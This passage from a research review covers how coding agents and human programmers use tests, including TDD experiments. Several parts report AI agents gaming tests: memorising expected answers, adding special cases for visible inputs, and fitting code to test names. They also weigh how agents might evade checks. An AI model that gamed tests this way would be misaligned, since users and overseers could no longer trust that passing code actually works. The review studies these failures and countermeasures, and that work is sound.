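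The models wrote each program once, with extended reasoning switched off, and did not run the tests. The researchers chose visible inputs on which the two rules disagree, so a program that followed the wrong rule would have failed the tests. An agent that ran them would have seen the failure and could then have adopted the right rule or added special cases. The experiment therefore shows that a sentence conveys a rule more reliably than three examples do, but it does not measure how often agents fit programs to the examples.

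Models also follow incorrect examples. On the introductory exercises in MBPP+, Qwen3.8 solved 70.9% of tasks from the description alone, 79.5% with correct examples added, and 47.4% with examples whose expected answers were wrong.

Telling a model to ignore the tests does not remove their influence. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five small models 148 hard programming tasks. They included all or about half of the tests in some prompts, and in some of those prompts they also told the model that it "must NOT use them" to write its code. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

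| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-4 | OpenCoder | Ministral | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 24.3 | 23.6 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| All tests | 50.7 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| All tests, use forbidden | 50.0 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 52.4 |
| Half the tests | 41.2 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 39.5 |
| Half the tests, use forbidden | 40.5 | 39.9 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 37.8 |

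The tests roughly doubled the success rates, and forbidding the models to use them made almost no difference to those rates. Under that instruction, three of the models did keep their code significantly closer to what they had written without tests. But, as in the experiments with buggy code, the models could not easily set aside what was in their context. The sentence that stopped cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment was a different kind of instruction, because it told agents what to do when a test and the specification disagreed.

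Much of the improvement may be harmless, because some descriptions omitted details that the tests required and no model could have guessed, such as the exact wording of an error message. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found harm. In one task, OpenCoder copied an empty data structure from a test into its program, which then failed to raise an error that the description asked for. The study's scores include the tests that the models had seen, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from better understanding and how much from fitting to the tests.

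### Ways to limit the fit, and their costs

For a second, preregistered round, Askarbekuly and colleagues added held-out data, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped memorising answers. Its programs also identified and split verses better than Claude's on the held-out data (an error of 0.085 against 0.121), so it had been capable of a good general solution all along. The researchers made all four changes at once, so the results don't show which ones mattered.

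Hiding tests from an agent keeps it from fitting its code to them, but also withholds useful information. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests visible in the project. Pass rates for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were 4 to 5 percentage points higher than with those tests hidden. The visible tests showed the agents when they had broken existing behaviour, and which names and conventions later requests relied on. A better specification could supply those names and conventions without revealing any tests.

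Hidden tests also have to be fair. A test that demands an exact error message the specification never mentions will reject good programs. And the tests stay hidden only as long as nobody tells the agent their results in detail, so a long project needs a supply of new ones.

The agent may not need to see the best tests. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave models three tests per task, chosen to detect either many faults or few. The stronger sets caught 92% of a separate collection of faulty programs, and the weaker sets caught 62%. The models wrote about equally good programs with either, with differences between −0.6 and +1.1 points. The intervals include a benefit of up to 5 points, and nearly all the faulty programs were artificial. Still, the result suggests showing the agent a few examples that explain the task and holding back the tests that are best at finding faults.

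Neither kind of test would have revealed Microsoft's missing libraries if the agent supplied the demo. Detecting that they were missing requires a check on what the user asked for. One option is to search the code for calls from the demo to the library, but an agent that knew about this check could add a call and ignore the result. The ablation is harder to get around because tests must fail when the library is disabled. However, someone has to identify the right function in each program and rerun the tests for each part.

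A third option is for the tester to write the demo, as the Microsoft researchers did for the runs without tests. Each demo took 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code, because every agent had designed its library differently. One demo at first supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting the demo lowered that run's score from 170 to 148. If the specification fixed the whole interface in advance, one demo could serve every submission, but agents could no longer design the interface themselves.

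Coarser feedback gives the agent less to fit its solution to. For this reason, the builder in Sion and April's framework receives failing inputs but not the test code, and the verifier reruns the whole frozen suite after each repair. If the same requirement has other tests, a special case for the reported input would not pass them. Repair is slower because the builder has less information. Even so, just learning that verification had failed helped agents complete more of the work in Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment.

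Nobody knows how coarse the feedback should be. The Microsoft agents saw only test names and results, and that was enough for them to fit their solutions to the tests. Ma and colleagues suggest showing only the number of tests passed, limiting the number of test runs, or giving a single verdict at the end, but they have not tested any of these.

Feedback of any kind also depends on a test failing. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed the hidden tests, depending on the method. In one configuration, the agent could revise its programs after a failure, but all 55 passed the visible tests, so it revised none of them, including the five that failed the hidden tests.

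## Experiments on test-driven development with human programmers

For more than twenty years, researchers have used held-out tests to study test-driven development (TDD) in human programmers. In TDD, a programmer writes one small test, makes it pass and moves on to the next. In a typical experiment, some participants work this way and others write their tests after the code. The researchers then run their own held-out tests on every program. *Quality* here means the share of these tests that a program passes, though some researchers count only the features a participant attempted.

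This design can show whether TDD leads to better programs, but detecting self-confirming checks requires measuring the quality of the participants' own tests, which few researchers have done.

### What the early studies compared

Published results on TDD conflict. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas et al., 2020) lists 36 earlier studies, with results ranging from 39% lower quality under TDD to 267% higher. Of the 28 with a usable figure, 20 favoured TDD, seven went against it and one found no difference.

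Of these 36 studies, 29 compared TDD with a waterfall process, in which programmers finish the whole program before testing it. George and Williams, for example, had 24 professionals write a bowling program in pairs. The TDD pairs' programs were 18% better and took 16% longer. But the experiment mostly compared testing with not testing, because most of the waterfall pairs left testing to the end and then never did it, as Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005) point out in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*.

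A fairer comparison is with *iterative test-last* work, where the programmer adds one small feature and tests it immediately before starting the next. Only five of the 36 studies used it, and four of those have a figure: −3%, −3%, +2.5% and +96%. The +96% comes from a study by Madeyski and Szala, which had a single developer according to *An Industry Experiment on the Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality* by Tosun, Dieste and colleagues.

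Many of the large gains came from case studies that followed industrial teams for months or years. Such teams usually build a different system with each method, and some adopted pair programming or other new practices at the same time, so TDD may not have caused the gains. But these are the only studies in which programmers had long enough to get good at TDD.

Reviews that pool such studies have the same problems. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) summarises the main reviews. Turhan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found a moderate improvement in quality, which was weaker when they considered only the most rigorous studies. Rafique and Misic's meta-analysis of 27 studies found a small improvement, which was larger in industry. But among the academic studies that compared TDD with iterative test-last work, TDD did worse.

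Munir and colleagues sorted 41 studies by rigour and realism. Tosun and colleagues report that the nine studies that scored high on both were seven case studies and two surveys, in which developers *perceived* an improvement. The rigorous but less realistic studies were nearly all experiments, and most found no difference.

One early experiment with professionals did look at the tests, but only by counting them. In *Evaluating Advantages of Test Driven Development*, Canfora, Cimitile and colleagues recruited 28 employees of a Spanish software company to write a program that analyses the words in a text. Each programmer spent one five-hour session using TDD and another testing after coding. TDD took about 60% longer, a statistically significant difference. The programmers wrote an average of 16.5 assertions with TDD and 14.8 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p =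 0.54).

Canfora and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that their results suggest TDD improves unit testing. Even a clear rise in the number of assertions would not have shown that, because the count includes wrong assertions as well as right ones. For the shop's discount function, `total(100) == 100` and `total(100) == 90` would each add one to the count, though they can't both be right. The study also did not measure whether the finished programs were correct.

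### The same small steps in a different order

Erdogmus and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of writing tests before the code rather than after it. Third-year computer science students in Turin built a program that keeps score in bowling, one feature at a time, and everyone was supposed to test each feature before starting the next. Of the 24 students in the final analysis, 11 wrote tests first and 13 wrote them after the code.

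The test-first students wrote 52% more tests per hour, or 28% more if we leave out two test-last students who wrote none. The average quality of the programs was about 2% higher in the test-last group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test-first group delivered 28% more features per hour, but this difference was not significant either.

Erdogmus and colleagues found that students who wrote more tests per hour also delivered more features per hour, and they suggest that TDD helps by encouraging people to write tests. The correlation is strong, but differences in programming speed could explain it more simply. Both rates divide by the same number of hours, so a fast programmer would score high on both even if the tests didn't help.

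Other researchers repeated the experiment and did not find that TDD led to more tests. In *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, Fucci, Turhan and Oivo gave students a simplified version of the bowling task in a single three-hour session and analysed 34 programs. The 18 students using TDD averaged 87.4% on quality and the other 16 averaged 89.9%. The two groups did not differ significantly in quality, productivity or number of tests. Fucci and Turhan had also found no significant differences in an earlier replication.

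In *Impact of test-driven development on productivity, code and tests*, Pancur and Ciglaric (2011) randomly assigned students, some alone and some in pairs, to TDD or test-last work over two years. They had both groups work in very short steps. They found no significant difference in productivity, code complexity or the share of acceptance tests passed. The effects slightly favoured TDD, but they consider them too small to matter much in practice.

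Students may not be representative, so Tosun and colleagues ran their experiment with 24 professionals at three sites of F-Secure, a security company. They also found no significant difference in quality. A weakness of the experiment is that participants used the two methods on different tasks. They first used iterative test-last development to write Mars Rover, a program that moves a vehicle around a grid. They then learned TDD and used it to write the bowling program and to extend MusicPhone, an existing concert recommendation system.

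The professionals were more productive with TDD on the bowling program than they had been with test-last work on Mars Rover. Their productivity then dropped sharply on MusicPhone, although they were still using TDD. The task can evidently matter more than the method, and changing tasks could also have hidden a real difference between the methods. The sample was also small; Tosun and colleagues had calculated that they needed 34 people for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

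To address the limits of single experiments, Santos and colleagues then ran 12, with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. All the participants were new to TDD and had two and a half hours for each task. On a scale from 0 to 100, average quality was 7.06 points lower with TDD than with iterative test-last work (95% interval −14.47 to 0.35). The interval just includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance, but any average advantage for TDD among these newcomers is likely to be very small.

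Results varied widely between experiments, and Santos and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the variation was real rather than sampling noise. At one company, where only eight people took part, TDD scored 67.6 and test-last work scored 50.4. The largest gap in favor of test-last work was at the second university, where TDD scored 36.2 and test-last work scored 65.3.

That largest gap may be due to the tasks rather than TDD. At the second university, the group size, mean, spread and median for TDD match those for Mars Rover, and the test-last figures match those for the bowling task. Apparently every student there used TDD for Mars Rover and test-last work for bowling. The bowling instructions divide the program into small numbered pieces, while the Mars Rover instructions leave that to the programmer. Students at several other universities also did much better on bowling. Without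 this experiment, the average disadvantage of TDD would probably be smaller.

### Order and the size of the steps

Changing the order of work tends to change the size of the steps too, as it did even in Erdogmus and colleagues' experiment. The test-first students wrote one test, then the code for it, then another test, while the test-last students finished a whole feature before writing all its tests. If the test-first group had done better, the reason could have been the order or the smaller steps.

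In the *Dissection* study, Fucci and colleagues tried to separate the two. They recorded what 39 professionals did in their code editors during workshops on TDD and iterative test-last work, and got 82 usable records of a person working on a task. They divided each record into steps, each ending when all the tests passed. The median step lasted about four and a half minutes. For each record, they measured the typical step length, how much it varied, and the share of steps that began with a test or consisted of refactoring (tidying the code).

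They put all four measures into a statistical model of quality and removed those that added too little to the prediction. The share of test-first steps dropped out. The model that remained was

quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × *length* − 0.43 × *irregularity* − 0.25 × *refactoring*

where *length* and *irregularity* are in minutes and *refactoring* is the percentage of steps spent on it. Shortening the typical step from 50 minutes to 8 goes with a gain of about 14 points. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the benefits claimed for TDD may come from working in small, steady steps and not from writing the test first.

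The evidence for small steps is weaker than the formula suggests. Nobody assigned the professionals to long or short steps, and a step ended only when every test passed, so a programmer stuck on a bug would record a long step because the work was going badly. The three measures together explain only about 12% of the variation in quality.

The data also do not show that order has no effect. The correlation between test-first work and quality was 0.12. With 82 records, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.33, and the upper end is about as large as the correlations for step length (0.27) and irregularity (0.36). Three of the four workshops also appear to be the ones that Tosun and colleagues describe, since the kind of company, the sites and the tasks all match, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence.

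The software that classified the steps counted a step as test-first if the programmer created a test, edited the code and then saw the test pass, even if the test had never failed. It also could not detect whether the programmer had already worked out the code before typing the test.

### How newcomers apply the method

People who have just learned TDD often don't follow it closely. In the three-hour replication of the bowling experiment, the students who were supposed to use TDD followed its cycle for 15% to 100% of their work, with a mean of 67%. Those who followed it more closely wrote slightly better programs. An increase of ten percentage points was associated with a 0.9-point increase in quality, which was significant only at the lenient 10% level. This may be because better programmers find TDD easier to follow.

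Fucci, Juristo and colleagues (2015), in *Towards an Operationalization of Test-driven Development Skills*, examined whether skill affected the quality of work by 30 professionals who had learned TDD in a week-long workshop and then used it to extend an existing program. They sorted the professionals into three groups by their programming and testing experience and how closely they followed TDD. Quality did not differ significantly between the groups, but the sample was small, and skill could have accounted for as much as 28% of the variation.

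Latorre found that professionals followed the test-driven development (TDD) cycle 80–90% of the time after enough practice. Müller and Höfer compared students with programmers who had used TDD for more than three years on average. The experienced programmers followed the method more closely and finished faster, but the quality of their programs was not significantly different. Neither result shows whether experts do better when they write tests first rather than last.

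### Measuring the tests themselves

Researchers often use *mutation testing* to measure how good a set of tests is. Software makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. These faulty copies are called *mutants*, and the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed.

Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span*, used this measure with 30 third-year students in Bari. The students used TDD in two sessions and any other approach they liked in two others. In each session, half the students did one of the listed tasks and half did the other.

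| Session | Method | Tasks | Assertions written (mean) | Mutation score (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Own choice | Bowling, Mars Rover | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| December 2016 | TDD | Game of Life, spreadsheet | 7.8 | 32.1 |
| 3 May 2017 | Own choice | Game of Life, spreadsheet | 7.9 | 32.0 |
| 4 May 2017 | TDD | Bowling, Mars Rover | 10.1 | 48.5 |

Across the two sessions for each method, the mutation score was 40.3 with TDD and 32.0 without it, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.045). The students also wrote more assertions with TDD. Their programs were no better, scoring 60.8 for quality with TDD and 61.2 without it.

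The whole gain in the mutation score comes from the last session. On the bowling and Mars Rover tasks, the score rose from 32.0 with the students' own methods to 48.5 with TDD, which they used about six months later. On the other two tasks they used TDD first, and the scores were the same. If the months in between improved their testing by the same amount in both comparisons, TDD and practice would each account for about 8 points. But the training in TDD took place between the November and December sessions, so only the bowling and Mars Rover comparison includes what the students learned from it, which would exaggerate the effect of TDD.

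The students' "own choice" could also mean writing all the tests at the end or writing none, so the difference can't be attributed to the order of writing tests and code. Pancur and Ciglaric, whose test-last group worked in short steps, found only a small difference in mutation score (a correlation of 0.13 with TDD, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.40). The interval is compatible with no effect and with a moderate one.

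Even a clear improvement in the mutation score would not mean fewer self-confirming tests. Baldassarre and colleagues made the mutants from each student's own program, including any mistakes in it. One of the standard changes their software makes is to replace `>` with `>=`, which is the correction that the shop's discount function needs.

Suppose one programmer has written the faulty function, with `amount > 100`, and a test that checks that `total(100)` is 100. The software changes `>` to `>=`, the mutant returns 90, and the test fails. This counts as killing the mutant, even though the mutant is the correct program. Another programmer has written the correct function and a test that checks for 90. The software changes `>=` to `>`, the mutant returns 100, and the test kills it too. Both programmers get the same credit for these mutants because the score measures how well the tests detect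 changes to a program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

The experiments with AI models that measured fault detection avoided this problem by also running the tests on a correct program. None of the results above for human programmers come from such a check.

### Tests that confirm what the programmer believes

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It would lead a programmer who thinks the discount function works to test orders of 50 and 150 euros, where it does work, but not 100, where it fails. The tests would then miss the bug even if all the expected answers were correct.

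Writing the tests first removes one source of this bias, because the programmer has no code to defend yet, but it does not change the programmer's beliefs about the requirement.

Canfora and colleagues may have seen this bias. When their professionals tested after coding, they tended to write large tests covering several methods and were more likely to overlook cases. However, this was the researchers' impression, and the number of assertions per method did not differ significantly between the two approaches. Erdogmus and colleagues checked their students' tests by hand and removed those that were empty, duplicated or bound to pass. This made their test count more meaningful but also removed some of the least demanding tests from the comparison.

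The tasks probably kept self-confirming tests rare. In the version of the bowling exercise that Tosun and colleagues used, the instructions for each of the 13 pieces include a sample input and the expected output. A programmer could copy these into a test before or after writing the code, so the order could make little difference to the answers the test checked for.

### What the experiments can show about order

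When newcomers work on small, clearly specified programs for a few hours, writing each test just before the code instead of just after it does not reliably improve quality. This is the best-supported conclusion about order alone, because both groups in the comparisons worked in small steps. It also limits how much harm self-confirming tests can have done in these settings. If test-last programmers had often approved their own bugs, and writing tests first had prevented this, the TDD programs should have been better.

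The conclusion doesn't extend to vague or changing requirements. Participants in the *Dissection* study knew all the requirements from the start, and the paper notes that writing tests first might help people discover missing or mistaken ones. The experiments also show little about writing a complete set of tests before any code, since most participants using TDD wrote their tests one at a time and could change them whenever they wanted. They cannot show what would happen if somebody else wrote the tests, because the same person wrote both the tests and the code.

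Researchers could measure how the order of writing tests and code affects self-confirming tests without recruiting new participants, by running each existing participant's tests on both their own program and a correct one. A test that passes on the participant's program but fails on the correct one is either self-confirming or depends on a harmless detail of the participant's design, and someone reading the test could tell which. The instructions for these tasks usually fix the names of the main functions, so many of the tests should run without changes. Santos and colleagues keep the code of consenting participants in an online repository, and if it includes the participants' tests, much of the necessary material already exists.

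## AI agents told to write their tests first

The human trials found no reliable gain from writing tests first, but some programmers now tell AI agents to do it. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison recommends the phrase "Use red/green TDD" as a short way to get better results from a coding agent. An agent that has to see a test fail and then pass should be less likely to deliver code that doesn't work or that nobody needs.

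In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler distinguishes three ways of using test-driven development (TDD) with AI. A person can write the tests and leave the code to the agent. The agent can write a failing test, which a person reviews before the agent starts on the code. Or a person can tell the agent to use TDD and let it do everything. Almost all the trials so far concern the third way, in which the agent writes both the tests and the code and can change either. Böckeler tried it on several tasks, with an AI model judging the results, and found no clear difference in quality.

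### Broken tests under a TDD prompt

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested a TDD instruction on the first 100 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent submits a *patch*, or changes to the project's code. Some tests then check whether the patch solves the problem, and others check whether it broke anything that used to work.

The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that the researchers had compressed (quantised) to fit on consumer hardware. One version used the default prompt, and another added instructions to write tests before the code, known as test-driven development (TDD). A third combined TDD with a map, a text file listing which tests cover which source files. The agent could look up the files it had changed, run their tests and fix anything it had broken.

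| | Default prompt | TDD instructions | TDD and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (of 100) | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests run on those patches | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

With the TDD instructions, the agent solved the same number of tasks but broke more tests. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions displaced information about the project from the small model's context. They also think the agent attempted bigger changes without knowing which tests were at risk. All the broken tests came from patches that failed to solve their task.

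The percentages of broken tests have different denominators because a task's tests are counted only if the agent submits a patch. An agent can therefore lower its rate by skipping risky tasks. The agent submitted 74 patches with the map and 86 with the default prompt. Of these, 25 (34%) broke at least one test with the map, compared with 26 (30%) with the default prompt, so the map has no advantage when patches are counted instead of tests.

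Alonso and colleagues prefer to count tests, because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than a patch that breaks one. That is reasonable, but it means that a handful of tasks determine the result. In one Django task, the default patch broke 4 of 352 tests and the TDD patch broke all 352. Without that task, the order reverses, with rates of 6.3% for the default prompt and 5.8% for TDD. In an Astropy task, the default patch broke all 322 tests and the TDD patch broke only 4. Without both tasks, TDD looks worse again, at 6.0% against 2.8% for the default prompt.

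The map's advantage depends on two tasks. One is the same Astropy task, where the patch written with the map broke 12 tests instead of 322. In the other, the default patch broke all 80 tests and the agent with the map submitted nothing. Without these two tasks, the default prompt broke 1.81% of tests and the map version broke 1.74%. A map of affected tests may still be useful for avoiding disastrous patches, but the fall from 6.08% to 1.82% is not evidence of a general improvement. The rise to 9.94% is also not good evidence that TDD instructions do harm.

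A second experiment tested a 20-line version of the instructions, together with the map, on 25 tasks using another small model. The agent solved 8 tasks with the instructions and map and 6 without them, and broke no tests either way. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests in either experiment and warn that larger models may respond differently to TDD prompts.

### Twenty-six prompts for one program

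Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* used a stronger model and far more runs, but mainly one task. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program in Rust for Zstd, a data compression format. Luu compared 26 prompts. Most named a technique or tool, such as TDD, fuzzing (bombarding a program with generated inputs) or software for proving that code is correct. One told the agent to make no mistakes, and one added no instruction. Luu ran each prompt about 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

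The prompt with no added instruction did well above average, while the TDD prompt did not do well. No prompt did dramatically better than the rest. Luu also tried a popular skill (a document of instructions for agents) that recommends TDD. It too did poorly when agents tried to follow that advice.

Luu had recorded a prediction that TDD would underperform, though with only 55% confidence, so this was not just one bad result picked out of 26 afterwards. Even so, with 80 runs per prompt, two prompts that both have a true success rate of 50% will differ by ten points or more by chance about one time in five. TDD's low ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of any large gain from it.

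Luu found that the agents often wrote the tests they would have written anyway and put them inside the named framework. Otherwise they tended to use the technique superficially. For example, in property-based testing, where a program generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them, the agents chose trivial rules or generated random inputs that were mostly invalid. When told to use formal methods, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. Luu saw much the same on an email protocol, with 40 runs per prompt.

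At the higher effort level, the agents usually got their own tests to pass, but the tests were poor. For example, agents tested a Zstd feature that handles four data streams with four identical streams. The expected answer was correct, but a program that mixed up the streams would still pass. Writing the test before the code would not make it better at finding that fault.

### Skills for test-driven development

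*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills by giving an agent the same tasks with and without each one. Its first version used Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code framework and included two skills for TDD. The pass rate rose from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks with a general TDD skill, but fell from 80% to 70% on ten tasks with a TDD skill for Spring Boot, a Java framework.

Each of these changes is a difference of one task. The agent passed four tasks instead of three with the general skill, and seven instead of eight with the Spring Boot one. It used 79% more tokens with the general skill and 37% fewer with the Spring Boot one.

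A later version of the benchmark tested each skill on ten tasks with four combinations of model and framework, and scored the share of checks that each solution passed. The general TDD skill raised this score by 2.1 percentage points on average, with results from −3.4 to +13.0 across the four combinations. The Spring Boot skill lowered it by 4.0 points on average, with results from −15.7 to +0.4. Neither average is statistically significant. With Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the combination used in the first version, the general skill lowered the score by 3.4 points and the Spring Boot skill raised it by 0.4, reversing the direction of both effects from that version. The tasks and scoring differed between versions, but a dependable effect should have kept the same direction.

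### Asking for tests, or asking for none

Without special instructions, models differ greatly in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote a new test file in 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one in 97.6%. The comparison is weak evidence of whether the tests helped, because the models differ in many other ways.

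Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompt but kept the model and tasks the same. They told two models to write at least one new test file per task, and told two others that nearly always wrote tests not to write any.

| Model | Added instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in share solved, points (95% interval) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
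| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371, 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317, 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300, 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. Kimi and DeepSeek clearly used fewer tokens, but they also solved slightly fewer tasks, and the intervals include losses of around six points. The tests may therefore have helped these two models, though they used a lot of tokens.

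GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt once per task, so some or all of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. Some of the original runs also used a different release of the agent software, which may also have caused some of the changes.

The instruction covered whether to write tests but not when, so an agent could comply by adding a test after finishing the patch. The experiment therefore measures the value of an agent's own tests, but not the value of writing them first.

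Many of these test files contained few real checks. In the original runs, five of the models wrote 44,196 statements that print a value and only 8,796 assertions. For the shop's discount function, such a file might print `total(100)` and leave the agent to decide, after seeing the result, whether it looks right. The agent has then fixed no check in advance, even if it wrote the file before the function.

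### Whether the agents worked test-first

An agent prompted to use TDD may not do so. In their survey of test-driven methods, Liang and colleagues distinguish between whether a skill includes a procedure, whether the agent follows it, and whether it contributes to success. In the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench, the agent had to find the skill and decide to apply it without being told to, so a zero effect could mean that TDD didn't help or that the agent never tried it.

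AI agents don't always follow even a simple instruction about tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2, when told to write tests, added a test file in 95% of the tasks where it had not written one before, and Gemini did so in 97%. But when told not to write tests, Kimi still wrote them in 30% of the tasks where it had done so before, and DeepSeek in 16%.

Checking the order in which an agent worked is harder than checking that a file exists. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 projects with the standing instructions that developers had written for the agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. Part of this split is artificial, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to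 only one commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

Voria and colleagues could only check instructions that leave evidence in a commit. For example, an agent can run a code style checker without leaving a trace in the files. Test-first instructions have the same problem, because if an agent commits a function and its test together, the commit doesn't show which came first or whether the test ever failed.

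A log of an agent's actions can show whether it wrote its tests first. *From Plan to Action* (2026) proposes measures of whether an agent goes through the phases it was told to follow, and in the right order. It also notes that several common agent frameworks already tell the agent to explore the project, reproduce the problem, write a patch and then validate it. Reproducing a problem first often means writing a small failing test, so an agent that isn't told to write tests first may already be doing so in part.

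*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-Coder 30B, running in one of these frameworks, reproduced the problem before its first edit in 94.4% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, but in only 7.1% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. A TDD instruction can change the order of work very little when the agent already reproduces the problem first, as it usually did on Verified, and a comparison of two prompts cannot show whether the agent was already doing so.

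Software can also enforce the procedure instead of leaving it to the agent. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes test-driven workflows in which software directs one model to build a web application and another to test it. On 20 applications, every test-driven version scored higher on average than the same coding agent working without the workflow. But these workflows also gave the agent test feedback and chances to repair its code, so the gain may not have come from writing the tests first. When other models filled the two roles, the tester sometimes gave wrong verdicts, and the developer wasted its repair attempts on code that already worked.

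### Where a gain could come from

If an agent produced better programs under a TDD prompt, it might be because writing tests improved its reasoning about the task. Yu and colleagues isolated this effect most directly by having models write tests that nobody ran. Writing these tests added only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

A TDD prompt also makes the agent do more work, and the extra work alone could improve results. Mohsin and colleagues tested a related idea by having an agent review its finished patch up to three times. They told it to assume the patch was wrong and not to infer the expected answer from the code's output. The agent used 4.6 times as many steps as in single attempts without review, but solved 184 of 500 tasks instead of 189. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. Extra work on the same solution is therefore not enough by itself to improve results, at least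 with this small model.

Extra text in the prompt could also affect the results. TDAD's TDD prompt was 119 lines long, and its default prompt was 49. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) controls for this in a different setting by giving some agents a sentence stating their budget and giving others with the same budget a neutral sentence of the same length. None of the TDD trials had a comparable control.

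There is more evidence that feedback from running the tests helps. In the later version of SWE-Skills-Bench, the largest gain for any single combination came from a skill for Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript programs. Without the skill, GPT-5.4 mini installed the required tools in only four of ten tasks, and in the other six it submitted code without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the tools and ran the tests in all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. In the other three combinations, the agents already installed the tools nearly every time, and the skill brought no consistent benefit. A TDD instruction should likewise help most when an agent would not otherwise run its tests.

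Mohsin and colleagues separately tested whether seeing a test fail helps. Their search system ran the agent's test on the patched project and again with the patch removed. A test that passed both times earned no credit, because it had not detected the problem. The system solved 52.8% of tasks with this second run and 47.4% without it. The run on the old code came after the patch was written, so the benefit of seeing a test fail does not depend on writing the test first.

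This check still misses an error that the test and the patch share. Suppose the shop used to discount orders above 50 euros, and the agent overlooks the word "inclusive" when it updates the function to the new rule. Its test passes only if `total(100)` returns 100. The test fails on the old function, which returns 90, and passes on the faulty new one.

The remaining possibility is that writing tests first makes them more independent of the solution. Konstantinou and colleagues isolated this effect by hiding the code from the model, which raised fault detection from 14% to 25%. A test-driven development prompt does not reproduce those conditions because it does not hide the code.

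The trials of TDD prompts and skills record whether the final program is correct, or how many existing tests it breaks. Like most of the human trials, they don't record whether a wrong program passed its author's own tests. TDAD's agent failed 69 tasks with the default prompt and 69 with the TDD prompt, but its own tests may have passed in far more of those failures under one prompt than under the other.

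## Training against checks fixed by someone else

A model prompted to use test-driven development writes both the tests and the code. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, someone else usually prepares the tests before the model's first attempt, so much of this training already fixes the checks before the solution.

Training takes thousands of tasks, so developers increasingly use agents to prepare them. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source projects. The researchers used these tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model.

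### How CodeMidas builds its tests

CodeMidas starts from code that already works. An agent picks a feature, removes its core and tidies what remains into a sensible starting point. It also writes a task statement that specifies the inputs, the required behaviour and the public functions a solution must provide. CodeMidas keeps the original code separately as a reference solution.

In the shop's project, the agent might delete the body of `total` and write that orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off. It would then choose test inputs based on that requirement, including boundary cases (say 50, 99, 100 and 150), run the original function on each and record the results as the expected answers. For an order of 100 euros, the expected answer is 90.

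Running the original code also records details that the task statement doesn't require. For example, the code might reject negative amounts with a particular error message when the statement asks only for a certain type of error. A test for the exact wording would fail good solutions, so an agent checks every assertion against the statement and loosens any that are too strict. If an assertion depends on a private part of the original code and no behavioural check can replace it, CodeMidas drops the task. The agent reruns the revised tests on the reference solution, and after that the tests don't change.

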